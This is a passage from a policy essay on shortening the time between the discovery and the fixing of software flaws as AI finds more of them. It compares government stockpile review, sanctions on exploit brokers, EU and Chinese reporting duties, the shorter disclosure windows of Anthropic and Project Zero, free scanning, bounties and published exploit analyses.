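Grayson Clary wrote in Lawfare in 2017 that a low rate of disclosure might be right. If outsiders find only 5.7 percent of a stockpile in a year, early disclosure protects few people. It also deprives the government of a working tool and may reveal how its agencies operate. In slides, Ablon suggested that flaws may stay secret so long because they are so numerous that fixing one makes little difference, or because they are so hard to find that nobody else will find the same one.

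AI has weakened the second reason, at least in code that many people search. It also weakens the first, because a software maker that learns of one mistake can now use AI to search all its code for others like it. Clary himself pointed out that RAND's figures do not cover theft, which ended the secrecy of the NSA's Windows tools.

The yearly review in step 5 suits a world in which secrets last for years. With RAND's hazard of 0.145 a year, a flaw has a 13.5 percent chance of becoming public between one review and the next. To hold that risk steady as the hazard rises, the board would have to shorten the interval in proportion. An alternative is an expiry date, after which the government must tell the maker unless the board votes again to keep the flaw. With an expiry date T years after the find, the average time a flaw stays secret is

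mean secrecy = (1 − e^(−h × T)) ÷ h

The table uses an expiry date of two years and considers only rediscovery.

| Yearly hazard | Mean secrecy without expiry | Mean secrecy with expiry | Review interval that holds the risk at 13.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.145 | 6.9 years | 21 months | 12 months |
| 0.29 | 3.4 years | 18 months | 6 months |
| 1.17 | 10 months | 9 months | 6 or 7 weeks |

Expiry dates on secrecy therefore help most with hard flaws that nobody else is likely to find. Flaws that others will soon find need frequent reviews, but a fixed schedule is a crude way to time them. An agency could instead search the affected software with each strong new public AI model and disclose any flaw the model finds.

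Agencies could reasonably object that an expiry date binds only the country that adopts it and destroys the most durable tools, which are the most expensive to replace. It could also tempt an agency to use a flaw more widely as the date approaches. The case for disclosure is strongest when an agency learns that a flaw has been stolen, because it then knows that somebody else has it. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA warned Microsoft after learning that its Windows tools had been stolen, and Microsoft released a fix a month before the leak. A rule could require agencies to warn the vendor whenever they learn of such a theft.

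The debate revived in 2026 without producing new rules. Healey and Daniel argued in September that the process must change because AI is finding so many flaws, and the security company Rapid7, which sells tools for managing flaws, has also called for an update. The president signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and security, on 2 June. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, complained that the order covers how the government should measure a model's ability to find flaws but not how those flaws should reach defenders. The White House does not appear to have replaced the 2017 charter.

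The number of flaws that AI can find may by itself force a change in policy. A board that considers flaws one by one could handle a year with 39 disclosures. But Anthropic reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects in 2026, and an intelligence agency with a similar model could presumably find as many. At that volume, the government would have to disclose whole classes of flaw by default and vote only on exceptions.

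### Sanctions on Operation Zero, and the Pall Mall Process

Peter Williams, who sold eight of his employer's exploits to the Russian broker Operation Zero, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, his contracts promised him further payments for supporting the exploits after the sale. A judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

On 24 February 2026, after the sentencing, the Treasury announced sanctions on the buyer. MeriTalk reports that they cover Operation Zero's owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Matrix LLC, and five associated people and firms. The sanctions freeze any assets they have in the United States and bar Americans from dealing with them. OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026), the notice from the Treasury's sanctions office, also warns of secondary sanctions, so a foreign bank that handles their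 money risks being sanctioned too. The State Department acted at the same time under a law against the theft of American intellectual property, which the government had never used before, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

Sanctions make it riskier for a Western researcher to sell to Operation Zero, and may lead some to submit flaws for bounties instead. They probably affect the broker's other business much less. Williams took his $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, according to Bloomingbit, and cryptocurrency is harder to block than a bank transfer. The notice also lists an associate with an address in Tashkent, so the network already reached beyond Russia. A researcher who avoids Operation Zero can still sell to a broker that no government has sanctioned.

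Defenders learned nothing about the flaws from the sanctions. The Treasury described the eight exploits only as proprietary tools made for the US government and certain allies. It did not name the products they attack, and neither it nor the Justice Department has said publicly whether anyone warned the makers. If nobody did, a Russian customer as well as an American one could use the exploits against people who rely on those products. The prosecution succeeded in punishing the loss of a secret, but that does not show that the flaws are closer to being fixed.

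Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 as a broader effort to limit the spread and irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 more than twenty states backed its voluntary code of practice, which asks governments to control how their own agencies buy and use such tools, to oversee vendors and to help victims. Supporters expect responsible governments to use their buying power, so that vendors that want contracts with them have to avoid abusive clients.

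Critics respond that the vendors with the worst records can sell to states outside the process, and that Israel, home to several leading spyware firms, did not sign. The chains of resellers that Roberts and colleagues describe also make it hard for a well-meaning government to know whom it is paying.

To shorten the lag, any such agreement should include a promise by governments to review the flaws behind the hacking tools they buy and to tell the makers of the affected products about them after a set time. Rules on who may buy these tools are also worth having because they can reduce the number of people attacked, but they don't by themselves reveal the flaws, so a hospital's administrators would learn about them no sooner.

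### Duties to report flaws to the state

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively using. *Policy Pulse* lists three deadlines: a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The company must also tell affected users about the flaw and what they can do about it.

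By the time the duty applies, the maker already knows of the flaw, so the exposure period is over. The law speeds up the response, because national teams can write detection rules and users can switch off a vulnerable feature while they wait for a fix. After less than three months, there is no public evidence of how much time this saves. There should be few enough cases to handle, since even VulnCheck's broad count included only 495 exploited flaws worldwide in six months.

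The main objection is that a list of unfixed flaws is valuable to spies. In October 2023 about fifty security experts signed an open letter against a draft of the law. They warned that dozens of government agencies would receive details of unfixed flaws, that some might use them for surveillance, and that the list would attract thieves. The final text lets a national team delay passing on a report for good security reasons. It also covers only flaws that attackers are already using. These are poor additions to a stockpile, since a flaw that somebody has caught in use has probably lost most of its value to a careful spy agency.

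China's rule is much wider. Since September 2021 makers have had to report every flaw they learn of in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, whether or not attackers are using it. Nobody may publish details before a fix exists unless the authorities agree, and nobody may share them with foreign organisations other than the maker. The rule encourages other finders to report to the ministry but doesn't require it. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division because one of the division's engineers had reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, to the developers abroad without promptly telling the ministry.

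A rule like this could shorten the lag within China, because the ministry can warn operators early. It also gives the state a steady supply of flaws that have no fix. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how flaw reports move from the ministry to other bodies, some of which work with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese groups' growing use of zero-days probably reflected the first full year of the rule.

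Neither finding proves that spies used a reported flaw. A rule that took effect in 2021 also doesn't obviously explain why the number of Chinese zero-days Google saw doubled in 2025. Still, a maker with staff in China has to assume that the state learns of a flaw within two days, perhaps weeks before customers get the fix.

The United States has set up a voluntary clearinghouse called Gold Eagle under the June executive order. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clearinghouse collects reports of AI-found flaws, checks them, merges duplicates and passes them to makers through an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Merging duplicates helps maintainers, who were receiving reports of the same flaw from several strangers. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller,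 2026), experts said the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

The EU's critics could make the same objection to Gold Eagle. The Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency run it with the Department of War, which includes the NSA. Wiley's alert describes no rule against using a submitted flaw before its fix is released. Such a rule would have little downside and would give companies less reason to withhold reports. Companies may also hesitate because the 2015 law that shields them from lawsuits when they share threat information was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it.

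### Shorter disclosure windows

AI companies and security researchers can change their own rules without waiting for a government. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) gives makers 30 days, down from 90, before Anthropic publishes a serious flaw, and 45 days for a less serious one. The change applies to reports from 1 January 2027.

Anthropic also shortened two other periods. If a maintainer doesn't answer, the company will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a fix is available, it will withhold the full technical details for 30 days instead of 45. The longest wait for those details was 135 days under the old rules. By the same calculation, it should now be 60 days for a serious flaw and 75 for others.

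Anthropic's reason is that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. A 90-day window made sense if a flaw would stay private for months, which Anthropic no longer expects. It reports more rediscovery as models improve but gives no rate.

Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in products from Google and other companies, announced a similar change three days earlier. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that the team now publishes every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The window falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Until November, a maker that fixed a flaw in time got another 30 days for users to install the update. Silvanovich thinks this grace period now gives a false sense of secrecy, because attackers can work out a flaw from its fix almost at once.

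Anthropic kept a grace period, and the evidence gives some support to both its approach and Project Zero's. Researchers had exploits for the PaperCut flaws within a day, but in VulnCheck's data attackers first exploited only about one new flaw in 500 during the month after publication. Project Zero's assumption is sensible for valuable targets, but attackers don't exploit most flaws.

The two also disagree about severity. Anthropic gives makers more time for less severe flaws, while Project Zero ignores severity, arguing that it affects how much harm an attacker can do but not how soon an attacker will find the flaw.

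A deadline helps when it makes the maker faster and does damage when the maker misses it, because everybody then learns of an unfixed flaw. Let p be the chance that attackers would find the flaw by themselves between day 30 and day 90, and let s be the share of makers who meet a 30-day deadline. Suppose that the others still take 90 days, and that everyone would have taken 90 days under the old rule. The shorter window then prevents an attack in s × p of cases, and it causes one that would not otherwise have happened in (1 − s) × (1 − p). It does more good than harm if

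s > 1 − p

| Attackers' yearly finding rate | Chance of a find between day 30 and day 90 | Share of makers who must meet the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.145 | 2% | 98% |
| 1.17 | 17% | 83% |
| 12 | 86% | 14% |

At the rate RAND measured before AI, a 30-day window would have been justified only if nearly every maker could meet it. For the most heavily searched software, it is justified even if most makers miss the deadline. The calculation overstates the benefit of a short window by assuming that a secret attacker does as much harm as publication. But it also leaves out a benefit of publication, which is that customers who know about an unfixed flaw can switch off the affected feature.

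Deadlines seem to make large companies fix flaws faster. Project Zero said in 2022 that makers took 52 days on average to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. But 52 days is well over the new limit, and the makers Project Zero consulted raised two objections that the formula doesn't account for. They might fix flaws with a deadline ahead of worse flaws without one, and makers who see no chance of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero is shortening the deadline in steps for these reasons.

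The shorter deadline is riskier for small projects than for the vendors Project Zero deals with most. Anthropic already had serious reports that were still unpublished after its 90-day deadline, and it has given those maintainers 30 more days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws have already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one. The maintainers either could not keep up or never answered, and a shorter deadline solves neither problem.

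Anthropic promises to send guidance with each report, to include a patch where it can, and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings. It will also negotiate separate timelines for systems that are hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws in the internet's technical standards. Project Zero has granted only five exceptions in twelve years, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

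OpenAI's plan, published in October, leaves more to the maintainers. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that its five stages draw on OpenAI's experience with PHP and that maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. This fits Emily Fox's view that disclosure depends on trust between people. But attackers were trying to exploit the PHP flaws before the embargo ended, which shows the risk of this approach.

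### Free scans, paid fixes and bounties

Maintainers can meet a shorter deadline only if they have the time and the tools. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched in October 2026, regularly scans important open-source projects with the company's strongest models and sends the findings directly to maintainers. It is free, but maintainers have to apply. Anthropic also offers eligible maintainers six months of its top subscription.

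Scanning can shorten exposure, because the maintainers may find a flaw that an attacker is keeping secret. It also adds to their repair work. Nobody reviews the scanner's findings before the maintainers see them, and about one in ten of the earlier findings that reviewers checked was wrong. This is presumably why the new 30-day and 45-day windows don't apply to unreviewed findings. The maintainers can work through the list at their own pace, but an attacker who runs a similar model over the same code gets a similar list.

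Most of the money has gone to finding flaws. Anthropic set aside $4 million for open-source security alongside $100 million in usage credits for Project Glasswing, according to *Policy Pulse*. If the labour for each accepted fix costs $1,500, the invented figure from the previous section, $4 million would pay for about 2,700 fixes. That is fewer than half the number of open-source findings that Claude had rated as serious by May. Germany funds maintenance more directly. Since 2022, its Sovereign Tech Fund has paid developers under contract to maintain widely used open-source code. Paid hours are slow to arrange and hard to measure, but AI has sped up review by people who know the project less than any other step.

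Public institutions are short of capacity too. The nonprofit MITRE manages the programme through which flaws get CVE numbers. Elizabeth Eigner, who works on cybersecurity policy at Microsoft, told the DEF CON hacker conference in August that flaws were arriving at an AI pace, "but we're still creating and processing them at a human scale", Cybersecurity Dive reported. If a scanner waits for a CVE entry before warning customers, a backlog of entries lengthens tooling time for everyone who uses that scanner.

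Some makers still have nobody to receive reports of flaws. In July, agencies from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, including the NSA, published a guide to setting up a disclosure programme that works with outside researchers (NSA, 2026). The advice is inexpensive to follow and could remove weeks of delay at a company where reports currently go to an unread inbox.

Bounties draw flaws away from brokers. A higher payment helps most where the seller has a choice of buyer, as with phone exploits. Any given bounty also becomes more attractive as rediscovery rises. Under the price formula, a buyer who values access at $1 million a year and discounts the future at 10 percent should pay less than Apple's top bounty of $2 million once the yearly hazard passes 0.4, which means an average secret life of two and a half years. Apple could outbid this buyer for flaws expected to last less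 than that without raising its offer, though a buyer who values access ten times as highly would still outbid Apple.

Bounties for ordinary open-source software can backfire. The curl project ended its bounty because it was overwhelmed by poor AI-written reports, although its maintainers have since acknowledged that a growing share of AI-assisted reports are good, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. When finding a flaw costs a few dollars, rewarding discoveries mainly produces more reports. Rewarding tested fixes that the maintainers accept would pay for the work that is in short supply, though someone would still have to review the fixes.

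### Publishing what captured exploits teach

When investigators catch an exploit, the software's maker fixes the flaw, but often little else reaches the public. To get more from each case, Project Zero keeps a public list of zero-days that attackers have used and publishes root cause analyses, which explain the mistake, outline how the exploit worked, and describe related mistakes to look for.

The best argument for publishing these analyses is the team's own count. By mid-June 2022 it had recorded 18 zero-days that year, and at least nine were variants of flaws that makers had already patched. The makers had fixed the original mistakes too narrowly, and attackers had found slightly different ways to reach them. A published analysis helps a maker fix the whole class of flaw. A defender could also give it to a model, almost unchanged, as an instruction to look for similar flaws, much as a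 code change led Google's Big Sleep to its first flaw.

One objection to publishing the analysis is that attackers can feed it to their own models. This objection is weaker now that working out a flaw from its fix can take a day or less instead of weeks. Attackers gain little from the analysis, while defenders who would never have studied the fix gain a good deal. A stronger objection, from the people who catch the exploits, is that a detailed account shows attackers how they were detected, so the next group will be more careful.

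A useful analysis of an AI-built exploit would describe both the flaw and how the attacker found it, including the model, the instructions and the number of attempts. Investigators seldom have this information, but AI companies do when the attacker used their models. Google's reports on groups such as APT45 show that companies can describe a technique without naming the victims. If companies regularly published such cases, with dates of first and last use, outsiders would also get their first direct measurements of how long a technique stays private. These reports would not cover attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers.

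### Ranking the policies

The earlier estimate put the lag at 7.2 months for a flaw in heavily scanned open code, 15.3 months for a phone flaw and 10.5 months for a technique that depends on a strong model. Changing one input at a time roughly shows the effect of each policy. The table starts with the policies that shorten exposure and ends with those that may not shorten the lag at all.

| Policy | Part of the lag | Assumed effect | Months saved | Main doubt |
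|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching and analysing more exploits | Exposure | Doubles the capture rate | 5.3 for phones, 1.7 for open code | Careful attackers leave few traces |
| Free scanning of open-source code | Exposure | Doubles rediscovery by defenders | 1.7 for open code | Adds to the repair queue |
| Two-year expiry for government-held flaws | Exposure | No secret lasts longer than two years | 2.7 for phones, almost none for open code | Covers only governments that adopt it |
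| Early access to strong models | Exposure | Defenders don't wait for an open model | 5.5 for techniques | Attackers may have private models |
| EU reporting duty | Tooling and early repair | Others hear within days | Perhaps a few weeks | Applies only after somebody catches the attack |
| Paid help with fixes | Repair | Halves repair time | 1 for open code, 0.5 for phones | Doesn't reach customers who install late |
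| Shorter disclosure windows | Repair | Slow makers speed up | Less than 1 | Exposes users of makers who can't keep up |
| Sanctions and the Pall Mall Process | None directly | Fewer buyers | None, unless governments also disclose | Sales move elsewhere |

China's rule is not in the table because its overall effect on the lag is uncertain. It may shorten the lag for Chinese operators and lengthen it for everyone whose systems contain flaws the state decides to use.

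The time these policies save can't simply be added up, and some of the savings depend on the order in which the policies arrive. The team in the earlier queue example can fix ten flaws a month and receives nine. If free scanning brings it one more genuine flaw a month, the queue grows without limit, and the time gained by finding flaws earlier is lost while they wait to be fixed. Paying for two more fixes a month before the scanning starts would keep the wait at two weeks.
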